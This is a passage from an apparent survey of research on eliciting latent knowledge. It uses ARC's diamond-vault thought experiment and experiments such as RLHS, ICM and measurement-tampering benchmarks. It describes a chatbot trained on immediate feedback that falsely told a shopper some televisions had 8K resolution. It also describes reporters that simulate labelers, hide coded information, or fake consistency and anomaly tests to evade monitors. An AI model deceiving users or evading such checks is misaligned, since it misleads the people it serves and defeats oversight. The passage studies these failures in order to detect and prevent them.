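Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested delayed feedback directly in *RLHS*, where they trained chatbots to advise shoppers, diners and students choosing courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, and the shopper has to ask about them. She then buys one product or nothing. Liang and colleagues score her true utility as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, they divide the lowest price of a suitable product by the price she paid. A shopper who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 scores 0.8.

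Some chatbots learned from feedback the shopper gave right after the conversation, and others from feedback she gave after buying something and finding out how it turned out. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model from Meta, simulated both the shopper and the outcome. The chatbots were two smaller Llama models. Each task had 10,000 comparisons for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,200 separate test examples.

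With immediate feedback in the shopping task, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero, so shoppers would have done better on average to buy nothing. In one conversation, a chatbot trained this way told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, when none did. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction and true utility rose together, and utility ended above zero. A chatbot trained with hindsight feedback told the same shopper that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

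Feedback based on part of the outcome narrowed the gap between satisfaction and utility, and feedback based on the full outcome aligned the two. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which human participants got better results from the chatbots trained on hindsight and were more satisfied with them. Those chatbots also did better on general tests of truthfulness, although they were trained only on shopping.

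This is good evidence that delaying judgment defeats a system that has learned to make a good first impression. But judging in hindsight is much easier in the shop than in the vault, because a television's resolution doesn't stay secret after delivery and the chatbot can affect the outcome only through what the shopper decides to buy. Liang and colleagues rely on the fact that the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by distorting its claims, even if the simulator makes mistakes.

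The vault's AI acts directly on the room and the sensors. A forecast must take the AI's plan into account to be useful for judging it, but that forecast will then include the false footage. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for using hindsight with AI systems that give advice than with systems that act.

### Removing the errors that remain

Any realistic labeling procedure will leave some errors, so Christiano and colleagues would penalize the reporter only if people find its answer unambiguously worse than an alternative, much as Christiano had already proposed with his paired answers. An honest answer should then almost never be penalized, even if it differs from what the labelers would have written.

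This scoring is too lenient when the reporter answers with probabilities. If the reporter gives a 10% chance that the diamond will stay in the room and it does stay, people can't be certain that 90% would have been a better answer. Christiano and colleagues would instead have the predictor produce one specific possible outcome at a time, and the reporter would be asked about each one. Each answer is then clearly right or wrong, and the engineers can estimate a probability by counting answers over many outcomes.

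Christiano and colleagues would also train another AI as a critic, to raise caveats about labels that people are confident in. The labelers might then often decline to answer, which does no harm if they are still justifiably confident in enough cases. They expect the critic's job to be relatively easy for an AI that can predict events, people's judgments and the truth.

A critic of this kind could point out the last 2 thefts if it had the predictor's information. Labelers could not set those 2 aside without also setting aside 900 safe scenarios that looked the same. But the engineers would need a way to make the critic use that information honestly, which is the problem they started with. A critic with only the labelers' evidence could only flag all 902 scenarios as possible tricks. It would still be useful for mistakes that people recognize once someone points them out.

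The tolerable error rate depends on how many examples the reporter needs. In ARC's illustration, a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples to learn honesty can tolerate any error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000. A set of that size has about a 90% chance of containing no errors if the error rate is 1 in 100,000, but only a 37% chance if it is 1 in 10,000.

Five independent sensors bring the error rate down to 1 in 100,000, even if every example is a harmful plan. If the reporter needs a billion examples, though, five sensors would leave an expected 10,000 wrong labels, and the owner would need nine to bring that down to one. Christiano and colleagues think an error rate of one in a billion is potentially achievable with realistic levels of care and paranoia.

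They are less sure that engineers can make do with fewer examples. A reporter might learn faster by sharing more of the predictor's computation, but that computation includes a model of people, so sharing it could favor the label simulator. They also expect an honest reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where translating from the predictor's concepts is complicated.

Carefully checking a billion labels would be expensive, so the last suggestion is to recheck only the labels that matter. Suppose the engineers have some unlabeled cases in which the direct translator and the label simulator would give different answers. If a handful of wrong labels tips the training towards the simulator, those labels must have an unusually large effect on the reporter's answers in these cases. Engineers can look for them with influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change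 if one training example were given more or less weight. They can then discard the suspicious labels or examine them more closely.

This remedy assumes that training would have produced the truthful reporter if not for a handful of wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues write that engineers would be "in a really good place" if that were so. If training doesn't favor the truthful reporter, removing every error only restores the tie between the two reporters.

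### What it would take to rely on independence

Christiano and colleagues consider it "at best an empirical contingency" that many independent sensors would protect the diamond. Even if the sensors fail independently against today's AI, they might all fail together against next year's.

The sensor arithmetic also shows why they think it is unstable to keep adding sensors to guard against one's own AI. Each time the search grows tenfold, the owner needs another sensor that fails for reasons unrelated to all the earlier ones. There are only so many ways to detect a missing diamond, and many of them depend on the same recorder or the same person reading the results. The owner also has strong commercial reasons to keep improving the search.

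Relying on an empirical fact, here that the sensors fail independently, is not much of a fault by ordinary engineering standards. Bridges depend on the strength of steel, and engineers measure it. An owner could try to measure independence too, by staging thefts and counting how many get past all five sensors. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmful plans would get past all five, he would need to stage about 300,000 thefts and have none succeed. That might be feasible in a simulation, but it would have to reproduce any weaknesses the real sensors share.

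The larger difficulty is where the staged thefts come from. If people or weaker AI systems design them, the result holds only for the kinds of theft they can think of, and the search may find others. Letting the search itself attack a test vault would be a fairer trial, but to count its successes, the owner needs another way to check whether the diamond is gone. If the tampering also defeats that check, he will record the plan as safe.

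## The case for choosing between reporters by something other than labels

If labels can at best produce a tie between the direct translator and the label simulator, choosing between them requires something else. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) supports this view with a theorem about training strategies that give an AI system feedback and depend only on its behavior. No such strategy is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This kind of training might still succeed most of the time, but anyone who wants a guarantee has to look at something besides behavior.

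One candidate is the way the reporter computes its answers. A regularizer is a training penalty on how a reporter works, such as its size or running time, and not on its answers. Training then minimizes

loss on the labels + *λ* × penalty,

where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. When the labels leave a tie, training favors whichever reporter has the smaller penalty. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for some feature of label simulators that a penalty could pick out.

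### What it costs to simulate better labelers

Under a penalty on running time, escalation can also put the label simulator at a disadvantage. To answer even one question, the simulator has to reconstruct what the labelers would infer from all their evidence, so it has more work to do if they start to use hindsight and x-rays. The direct translator's task stays the same, because it can reuse what the predictor has already inferred about events in the room to forecast the footage.

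This example uses invented costs and the mismatches from the earlier table of 1,000 vault scenarios. A reporter's score is its number of mismatches plus 0.1 times its cost, and the lowest score wins. The camera simulator costs 10, the hindsight simulator 25, the x-ray simulator 70 and the direct translator 45.

| Labels | Direct translator | Camera simulator | Hindsight simulator | X-ray simulator |
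|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 44.5 | 1 | 32.5 | 45 |
| Hindsight | 14.5 | 31 | 2.5 | 15 |
| X-ray | 6.5 | 39 | 10.5 | 7 |

The lower score wins. With camera labels, the camera simulator wins 1 to 44.5, and with hindsight labels, the hindsight simulator wins 2.5 to 14.5. With x-ray labels, the translator wins 6.5 to 7. Its mismatches with the labels add 2 points to its score, but it uses fewer resources than the x-ray simulator, which saves it 2.5. The regress ends with the x-ray labels even though they are still wrong about two thefts.

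The result is fragile. If the translator costs 60 instead of 45, it loses to the x-ray simulator by 8 to 7. In general, it beats the simulator of the procedure that supplied the labels only if

*λ* × (simulator's cost − translator's cost) > translator's mismatches.

The engineers also have to choose *λ* well. If the translator's cost is 45, it wins under x-ray labels only when *λ* is between 0.08 and 0.3. Below that range, the x-ray simulator wins because its perfect fit outweighs its cost. Above it, the hindsight simulator wins because its low cost makes up for its 8 mismatches. If the translator's cost is 60, it cannot win at any value of *λ*. The owner of a real vault could not calculate the right range, since he would not know how many thefts the x-ray misses or the cost of translation.

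An engineer could instead train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. Christiano and colleagues say they would do this if they were given a powerful AI and had little time to prepare. They reason that a reporter that fails will probably do so by imitating people, so an alarm that people would not have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it. This argument no longer holds if the engineer trains any of the reporters to give alarming reports, or to differ from the others for the sake of variety.

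ARC's version of the penalty applies to every question the reporter answers, so it grows with the data. This is an advantage over the fixed penalty considered earlier, which wrong labels eventually outweighed as their number grew.

The example depends most on the assumption that the computation the simulator needs jumps from 25 to 70 when the labelers get an x-ray. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had argued that predicting one more instrument's readings need not take much more computation. In its review of the contest entries, ARC allowed that a simulator of people with AI assistants might be too slow or too complex to compete. But it wrote that this would require a new argument for why that simulator is complex, and a way to ensure that the complexity matters for predicting the training labels. A simulator that found a shortcut to the labelers' conclusions would avoid most of the computation.

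### When translation becomes expensive

Christiano and colleagues began with a penalty on a reporter's complexity, meaning how much information it takes to specify the reporter. One simple penalty is the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters. A translator seems simpler than a label simulator, because it only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor, while a label simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works.

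Their counterexample is a predictor so large that translation becomes the larger task. They make it precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by three fixed rules. Suppose this grid is the whole world, and the predictor models every cell. People see only the number of live cells in each large block and think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally.

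A translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. A simulator stores only people's rules for how objects behave. As objects get larger, those rules grow more slowly than the patterns, so the translator eventually becomes the more complicated reporter. The translator can also become slower than the simulator, because it has to check every cell of a pattern while people work from coarse totals.

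The same concern applies to real predictors, even if they don't resemble a grid. If a predictor has 10 trillion variables, the translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question. As predictors grow, there is no obvious limit to how much computation the translator needs, while the labelers' model of the world stays the same size.

The argument about running time is less one-sided than the one about complexity. The simulator has to do its own inference, and some inference problems are extremely hard. A translator that reuses the predictor's inference may save more computation as the predictor improves. For this to help, the training set needs questions that people can label correctly, that the predictor has already worked out, and that a simulator could answer only with a great deal of computation. A question about an encrypted message doesn't qualify, because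 the predictor probably couldn't decrypt it either.

The counterexample is therefore a training set in which the necessary inference is fairly easy. Christiano and colleagues write that it offers "much more hope" than the earlier ones. An engineer might avoid it by finding the right dataset, but she can't avoid the complexity counterexample if the predictor is large.

They would also settle for a partial success. If the fastest reporter contained a direct translator along with other shortcuts, people could use imitative generalization to search for those parts separately, then keep the translator and discard the shortcuts. They think there is a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough for this.

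### Penalizing the use of the finished forecast

The predictor computes what happens in the room before it computes the later footage. A label simulator needs that footage, but a translator can read the intermediate results. Engineers could penalize each reporter for its own computation plus all the computation the predictor did to produce whatever the reporter reads.

Suppose a robber takes the diamond from behind a screen, which later tears. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft, but the simulator also needs the predictor to have computed whether the screen will tear where people can see it.

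However, what people will believe may be determined before what is true, as when the robber alters the camera before deciding whether to steal. A fast reporter could stop and answer "safe" as soon as it found either that the diamond will stay in the vault or that people will think it will. If this shortcut ever saves time on the training set, training may produce a reporter that uses it.

Engineers could also penalize a reporter for working with many predictors. A translator fits one particular predictor. It might determine whether the diamond is in the room by comparing that predictor's 38th and 187th variables, and its answers would be gibberish if engineers attached it to a predictor that used those variables for something else. A label simulator only has to find the footage and the actions, so it would work with many predictors.

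Training could defeat this penalty by producing a reporter that tests whether the predictor is the expected one, then simulates people if it is and gives nonsense if it isn't. The test can be specified briefly when the predictor is simple to describe, and even a huge predictor can be simple to describe. For example, a physical simulation may track vast numbers of atoms that all obey the same few laws.

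### Answers that have to fit together

A reporter's answers may each look reasonable but together form a suspicious pattern. For example, two plans might involve nearly identical actions and footage, but the tampering could be obvious in one and invisible in the other. If a reporter mentions tampering only in the obvious case, it is probably simulating people. Christiano and colleagues proposed looking for such patterns and penalizing them.

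In their more detailed example, some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which looks innocent but is the first step in corrupting the camera. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and the vault has a 1% chance of doing so. The predictor gives these plans a 49% chance of tampering. People notice the memory access but don't understand it, so they think the chance of tampering is 1%.

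The forecast footage shows a safe diamond for about half of these plans. A label simulator attributes each such case to either tampering or a successful defense, as people would. Since people think these are equally likely, it reports each for about 25% of the plans. It almost never reports both, because either one alone explains the footage. Two unrelated events that each occurred in 25% of the plans would occur together in about 6%.

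The direct translator reports tampering for 49% of the plans, a successful defense for 1% and both for about 0.5%, as we would expect if the two were unrelated. People can spot the difference without understanding the memory trick. They only have to see that these plans make the diamond look safe far more often than expected, and that one reporter reports tampering and safety together suspiciously rarely.

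Checks of this kind could make dishonesty difficult, because a bad reporter would have to keep its answers consistent with those it would give for many other inputs, without knowing which ones people will compare. In a similar result from complexity theory, someone who can question two powerful provers separately can verify many more claims than someone who can question only one, because the two provers can't agree in advance on a false story that covers every question.

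The counterexample is a reporter that adjusts its answers to look consistent. It starts with the label simulator's answers, searches for combinations that would produce a suspicious correlation, and shifts those answers in the opposite direction while still accounting for the footage. ARC suspects that this can always be done. If it couldn't, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people usually also need a preference for simple theories that have worked before.

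To shift its answers in the right direction, the reporter has to identify where people's expectations are wrong. A model only twice the size of the people's own might reveal these errors without many slow runs of the predictor. Running that model many times would take almost no computation compared with translating from a predictor a trillion times as large as the people's model. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight" and think some consistency check may still give translation a large advantage.

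### Useful answers and altered predictors

Many entries in ARC's 2022 contest relied on the fact that the translator's answers can differ between two scenarios with identical footage, while the label simulator's can't. The translator's answers therefore seem to include more of the predictor's inferences. Entrants proposed training a second AI to do some task using the reporter's answers, and rewarding the reporter if the second AI did well. The most common task was to guess the predictor's internal values.

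But a reporter can convey information without being truthful. It could use its choice of words as a code, or give coded answers to questions whose answers people don't know. The Alignment Research Center thought engineers could block simple codes by allowing only a few possible answers to each question and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other.

ARC then described a code that passes those tests because the reporter invents a complete and consistent story and hides information in the details. For example, the reporter could say anything about the dark side of the moon, since nothing in the vault depends on it. Engineers could leave out irrelevant questions, but whenever tampering is possible, the footage also doesn't settle many relevant details, including whether tampering took place. Even the answer to that question could therefore become part of the code. ARC gave prizes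 to proposals that only this counterexample defeats, and it regarded the existence of an efficient code of this kind as a substantial extra assumption.

Abram Demski's entry was the only one to use the reporter to alter the predictor. Suppose the reporter answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault. Engineers look for the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that would change the answer to "no". They rerun the later parts of the predictor's computation, ask the reporter other questions about the altered situation, and have people judge whether the answers are plausible.

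If the reporter is a direct translator, the smallest change should remove the diamond from the predictor's model of the room, and the other answers should change to match. If it is a label simulator, the change has to alter what people would conclude from the footage. Such a change may not correspond to any sensible event in the room, so some of the other answers may be wrong.

This works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of the predictor's variables. If the predictor instead keeps a list of statements in some internal language, with the entry about the diamond in a different place each time, it is much harder to define a small change to that one fact.

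The Alignment Research Center also found a way for a reporter to fake the whole test. The reporter checks one fixed part of the predictor's state, which serves as a signal. If the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates people. If somebody has altered it, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond is gone", and simulates people who are supposing this. Altering the signal is a smaller change than altering the room, so the engineers' search for the smallest change selects the signal, and the reporter's answers are then fully consistent with each other.

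### The normal reason for a diamond on camera

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is "no longer pursuing" most of the ideas in its 2021 work, according to *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. The idea it kept grew out of the consistency checks. A translator's answers are consistent because they follow regularities in the predictor, while a simulator's are consistent because it searches for a consistent story. If engineers could trace why a reporter's answers are consistent, they could tell which of the two it is.

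Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies this idea to the predictor itself. The engineers collect situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does. This appearance is very specific: millions of pixels show what looks like the same diamond from several angles over a long time. Something in the predictor's computation must explain why it forecasts this pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras record light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, the engineers ask whether the diamond appears in the forecast for this normal reason.

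Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same, but its explanation changes, since the fake looks right only because the robber copied the original. Even a replica that matched the diamond atom for atom would count as an anomaly. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because the forces between them resist small disturbances, whereas the robber caused a huge disturbance and then restored the arrangement. The method could flag both thefts even if nobody had labeled a similar theft or understood how either was done.

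A predictor may forecast a safe diamond for several reasons, some of them bad. Suppose the diamond appears safe in 1,000 training cases. In 990 nobody tries to steal it, in 9 the vault stops a robber, and in 1 there is tampering that nobody notices. The engineers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad reasons account for at most 2 cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 998 cases might therefore be the complete set of good ones.

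The first two reasons cover 999 cases, so the engineers can't rule out that tampering is bad. If they leave out the vault's defense instead, the remaining reasons cover only 991, which is too few. They therefore flag a new plan that relies on tampering but pass one that relies on the familiar defense.

This method can also reject good plans. If the vault had stopped a robber in only 1 of 1,000 training cases, an explanation that left out its defense would still cover the other 999, and the engineers would have to treat the defense with as much suspicion as tampering. A good defense that the AI had just invented would look equally abnormal.

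ARC suggested using two instruments, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, and asking why their readings agree. If the vault stops a robber by some new method, the readings agree for the usual reason, that the diamond is still on the plate, but if a robber fakes both readings, they agree because he made them match. A test based on the reason for the agreement would accept the new defense and flag the robber. ARC thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation, but mostly put it aside until it understood explanations better.

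The biggest gap is that nobody has an adequate definition of such an explanation or an efficient way to find one in a large network. ARC found cases in which its methods for finding explanations fail. It suspects that training could not find the direct translator in those cases either, even with correct labels, so the difficulty may not be specific to this method.

Detecting an abnormality may be easier than explaining it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a monitor might not need a detailed description of each mechanism in a network. The monitor would still need a reliable way to divide the network into separate mechanisms, but current methods identify active features rather than active mechanisms.

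Early detectors have had trouble telling abnormal cases from normal ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) measured how often a detector gives an abnormal case a higher score than a normal one. Guessing would score 0.5. On the SciQ test questions, the best results of several detectors ranged from 0.38 to 0.64. These results are poor, but one dataset can't settle how well such detectors work in general.

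Many detectors look for unusual patterns in a network's internal activity. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) points to evidence that an adversary can disguise those patterns, and uses influence functions instead. Influence functions are a more promising way to detect tampering that a search selected for escaping earlier checks, but the search might also find tampering that escapes them.

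ARC's most recent account of its plans is *Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 by its returning executive director. ARC now wants to explain how a trained network produces its behavior, use the explanation to predict how the network will behave in new situations, and then use those predictions to build a better training loss. ARC is betting that every such behavior has a good explanation, which the director considers very likely, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he puts at less than 50-50. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

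The vault proposal has become less central to this plan. A footnote to *Returning to ARC* says that ARC has recently spent little time on defining a loss by the causes of a regularity, because it expects the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient. Neither fact suggests that the method fails, but nobody can test it properly on a large predictor until somebody can produce the explanations it compares.

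### Truth as a hidden cause

Engineers could also treat a label as a record that a particular person said "the diamond is in the vault" at a particular time, instead of training a reporter to reproduce that statement. Whether the diamond is there would then be a separate, hidden variable that the model has to infer.

This is part of a design called Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and others set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The AI would look for compact causal theories that relate the statements it has observed to hidden ones. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version. That version first turns most ordinary text into records of the form "someone claimed this", with the source and date. It uses plain factual statements only for direct measurements, completed computations, proven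 results and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. A network then learns to estimate how probable each hypothesis is, given all the records.

In the 1,000 vault scenarios, the camera labelers write "present" 940 times and are wrong in 40 of those cases. A model that treated the labels as claims, and had learned how often the camera misses thefts, would assign a 4.3% chance of theft after an ordinary "present". It would assign a much higher chance if its other evidence suggested the footage was false.

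A model with one variable for the diamond and another for the label can predict that the labeler will write "present" and still infer that the diamond is gone. The false footage that the labeler saw explains the wrong label. Wrong labels therefore no longer put a truthful reporter at a disadvantage, as they do under the earlier formula, which compares how well two reporters predict the label.

But something has to fix the meaning of the hidden variable. In one model, the variable named "the diamond is in the vault" might track whether the diamond is there. In another, it might track whether a careful investigator would conclude that the diamond is there, while a different variable with no familiar name tracks the diamond itself. Both models could fit the evidence equally well, giving the same probability to every label, video and x-ray reading, yet an engineer who asked about the diamond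 would get different answers from them.

A preference for compact theories could help. Sentences about diamonds also occur in geology, chemistry and the jewelry trade, where an investigator's conclusions about a vault rarely matter. A model in which "diamond" refers to the stone can use one meaning everywhere, while the alternative needs a separate meaning for the vault, based on what an investigator would conclude. This is a good reason to expect the right meaning when the model's concepts resemble ours. Under a severe ontology mismatch, however, the connection between the network's concepts and the word "diamond" may be so complicated that a description of what investigators conclude is shorter. ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty then applies again.

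Direct measurements could also anchor the meaning, because the design records them as plain facts. In the vault, though, somebody has to decide what the camera measures. Entering "The diamond is in the vault" as a fact would anchor the variable directly, but the entry would be false whenever the camera's image was misleading. It is safer to enter "The camera recorded these pixels" and leave the diamond's location to inference. Bengio and colleagues prefer caution and treat most ordinary sources as claims. They write that the meaning of a hidden statement "must still be anchored by the broader pattern of contextualized evidence", and they list requirements for the processing stage that would achieve this, but they do not provide a finished algorithm.

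Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm when a guardrail screens its answers. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that coordinated errors are rare among the networks training might start from. Their training also never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, so nothing in it directly favors those errors.

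The label simulator casts doubt on the assumption that coordination is rare. If "the diamond is safe" comes to mean "people would conclude that the diamond is safe", that single change produces wrong answers about every undetected theft. The proof also measures safety against the probabilities that ideal reasoning would reach from the data, not against the facts, so it can't rule out this change of meaning unless the data and the preference for compact theories already do.

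## Experiments on what models learn from flawed labels

Even if the label simulator fits the labels best, training may produce a reporter that tells the truth. To see what happens in practice, researchers have trained models on labels with systematic mistakes, on correct labels for easy cases, and on no outside labels. They then checked the models' answers in cases where the truth differs from something else the models might have learned to report, such as a labeler's opinion.

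Optimists expect training to find the truth because a capable model already represents it well. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* about strong models that learn from weak supervisors. They accept that a strong model could learn to imitate its supervisor, mistakes included, since it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. But they argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some representation of whether the code does what the user wanted, in which case "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows." The labels only have to indicate which of the model's concepts the question is about, and the model can then use that concept to answer correctly where the labels are missing or wrong. Burns and colleagues also mention Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to develop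 "natural abstractions", which would be easier to elicit.

However, a model trained on human writing also learns much about what people believe. Burns and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect future superhuman models to have prominent representations of human behavior. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, may therefore teach the model to represent both the truth and the labeler's opinion. The optimists' argument makes it plausible that the truth is easy to find, but the labeler's opinion may be just as easy to find.

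### Labels that a model makes for itself

Some of the best recent evidence for the optimists comes from a method that needs no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that takes a language model that has only been pretrained and searches for a set of labels the model can easily predict from one another.

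Suppose *D* is a set of claims *x*ᵢ, each with a label *y*ᵢ, such as "true" or "false". ICM looks for labels that give a high value to

*U*(*D*) = *α* × Σ log *P*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labeled claims) − *I*(*D*).

*P* is the probability the pretrained model assigns to a label given the other labeled claims. *I* is the number of contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both labeled "true". *α* sets the balance between the two terms. Without *I*, the algorithm could get a high score by labeling every claim "true", because each label would be easy to predict from the rest.

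There are too many possible labelings to try them all. ICM begins with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most probable, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, early in the search, some that lower it, so that it can recover from a bad start. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the finished labels.

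They tried this on four tasks. The model had to check solutions to math problems (GSM8K), reject common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca), and decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives accuracy in percent after training on each of three kinds of labels. The first column uses correct labels, except on Alpaca, where it uses ordinary human labels. The second uses labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI.

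| Task | Correct or human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Better reply | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Blog authors | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The blog task is the most relevant to label simulation. Five human annotators labeled 100 test pairs with 60% accuracy. A model that answered as they would should also score about 60%, but ICM reached almost 80%. The misconceptions task also supports the optimists, because a model that relied on popular belief would do badly on it.

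The reply task is weaker evidence because Wen and colleagues define the better reply as the one that most of four people preferred, so a model could do well by predicting majority opinion. Similarly, on the misconceptions task, a model that simulated a careful person with a good reference library might do as well as one that reported the truth.

ICM also has no labeler whose mistakes the model could predict. It tests whether a model can easily find the concept of truth, but not whether a model would still learn the truth from labels that are sometimes wrong. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods of this kind as a form of regularization, in which the pretrained model determines which sets of answers count as simple. Since that model learned from human-written text, ICM should favor whichever concept most easily explains that text. That concept could be truth,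 or it could be what well-informed people would say.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random. The ICM labels always gave substantially better results, perhaps because they fit the model's understanding of the task. A model can therefore learn different things from two sets of labels with the same error rate.

ICM fails when the model lacks the relevant concept, or has it but would not think to apply it. To show this, Wen and colleagues imagined somebody who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because coherence could not reveal an unusual preference that nobody had mentioned. The same limit could apply to a predictor with a severe ontology mismatch. If "the diamond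 is in the room" is not a natural concept for it, the most coherent labels may describe something else.

In a larger trial, Wen and colleagues trained two assistants based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. One learned from human labels and the other from ICM labels on 5,000 pairs of replies. The two did equally well on average, though the ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding. In an earlier version of the paper, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reported that the assistant trained without human labels won 60% of direct comparisons. In both versions, other reward models (models that score replies) judged the assistants. These trials show that ICM can replace human labels in ordinary training, but they don't measure how truthful either assistant is.

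### When another concept is more prominent than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when other features of the data compete more strongly with truth. They used prompting methods, including one similar to ICM that takes less compute, and probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Some probes learned without labels. Another learned from correct labels on a very easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and was then tested on much harder claims. This closely resembles ARC's first plan, which was to train the reporter on easy cases.

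The researchers took math problems with one correct and one incorrect solution and added a line saying that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The character's opinion therefore gave no evidence of which solution was correct, but most methods still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to a random solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense mostly changed it by less than 2. Farquhar and others had already found in 2023 that one type of probe could pick out a character's opinion instead of the truth.

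Another test used statements from a fact-checking website, each labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. The two labels were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked which statements were accurate, the answers from almost every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. This included the probe trained on number comparisons, even though all its training labels were correct.

This is good evidence against the view that correct labels on easy cases will reliably lead a model to the truth. But the model in the politics test was fairly small (8 billion parameters) and may not have had the facts needed to judge the statements, and by ARC's standard, a wrong answer given in ignorance is not a failure. The math test is more convincing, because the same methods were more accurate on the same problems before the researchers added the character's opinion.

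A third test gave the optimists some support. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones, and the available training examples were 99% or 100% safe. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. No method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. The number-comparison probe, which did not use them, scored 0.87 on a model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on the smaller model. What the probe learned from correct labels on a trivial task therefore carried over surprisingly well in the larger model, though a comparison of two models doesn't establish a trend.

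Canavan and colleagues also mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. The methods were about as confident in judging the opinions as in judging the math. A vault owner could not rely on such a reporter to indicate when it was unable to judge a question.

Combining several probes, or adding unsupervised training to easy labels, helped in some tests but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues stress that such failures can go undetected. These methods are most useful when nobody has correct labels for the hard cases, but without those labels nobody would notice that a probe was tracking political leaning instead of accuracy.

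### Learning two answers at once

When the training labels fit several concepts, engineers could try to train a classifier for each and choose between them later. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this. Suppose every husky in a set of training photographs stands on snow and no other dog does. A classifier could learn to recognize either huskies or snow. ACE trains two classifiers on the same labels, then shows them new, unlabeled photographs, including some of huskies on grass.

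At first the two classifiers may differ only slightly. ACE finds the new photographs on which they disagree most and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently about those, while both continue to match the original labels. If this works, a small accidental difference grows until one classifier recognizes huskies and the other recognizes snow.

Daniels and colleagues tried this on photographs of birds whose backgrounds usually, but not always, match the type of bird. Both classifiers learned only from labels for the birds. In one version of ACE, one classifier identified the birds with an average accuracy of 92.8%, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. On the hardest combination of bird and background, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 70.9%. The other classifier identified the backgrounds with 90.7% accuracy.

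A direct translator and a label simulator could in principle give different answers in the same way. To test something close to this, Daniels and colleagues used a benchmark based on ARC's vault. The benchmark comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) and contains thousands of short computer programs in which a vault initially holds a diamond. A protector and a robber each carry out a few commands. The program then makes three measurements: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

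In one example, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. The protector's commands have already changed the vault so that it always reports a high shine and prints "Diamond". All three measurements therefore indicate that the diamond is there, even though it is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the diamond is still there.

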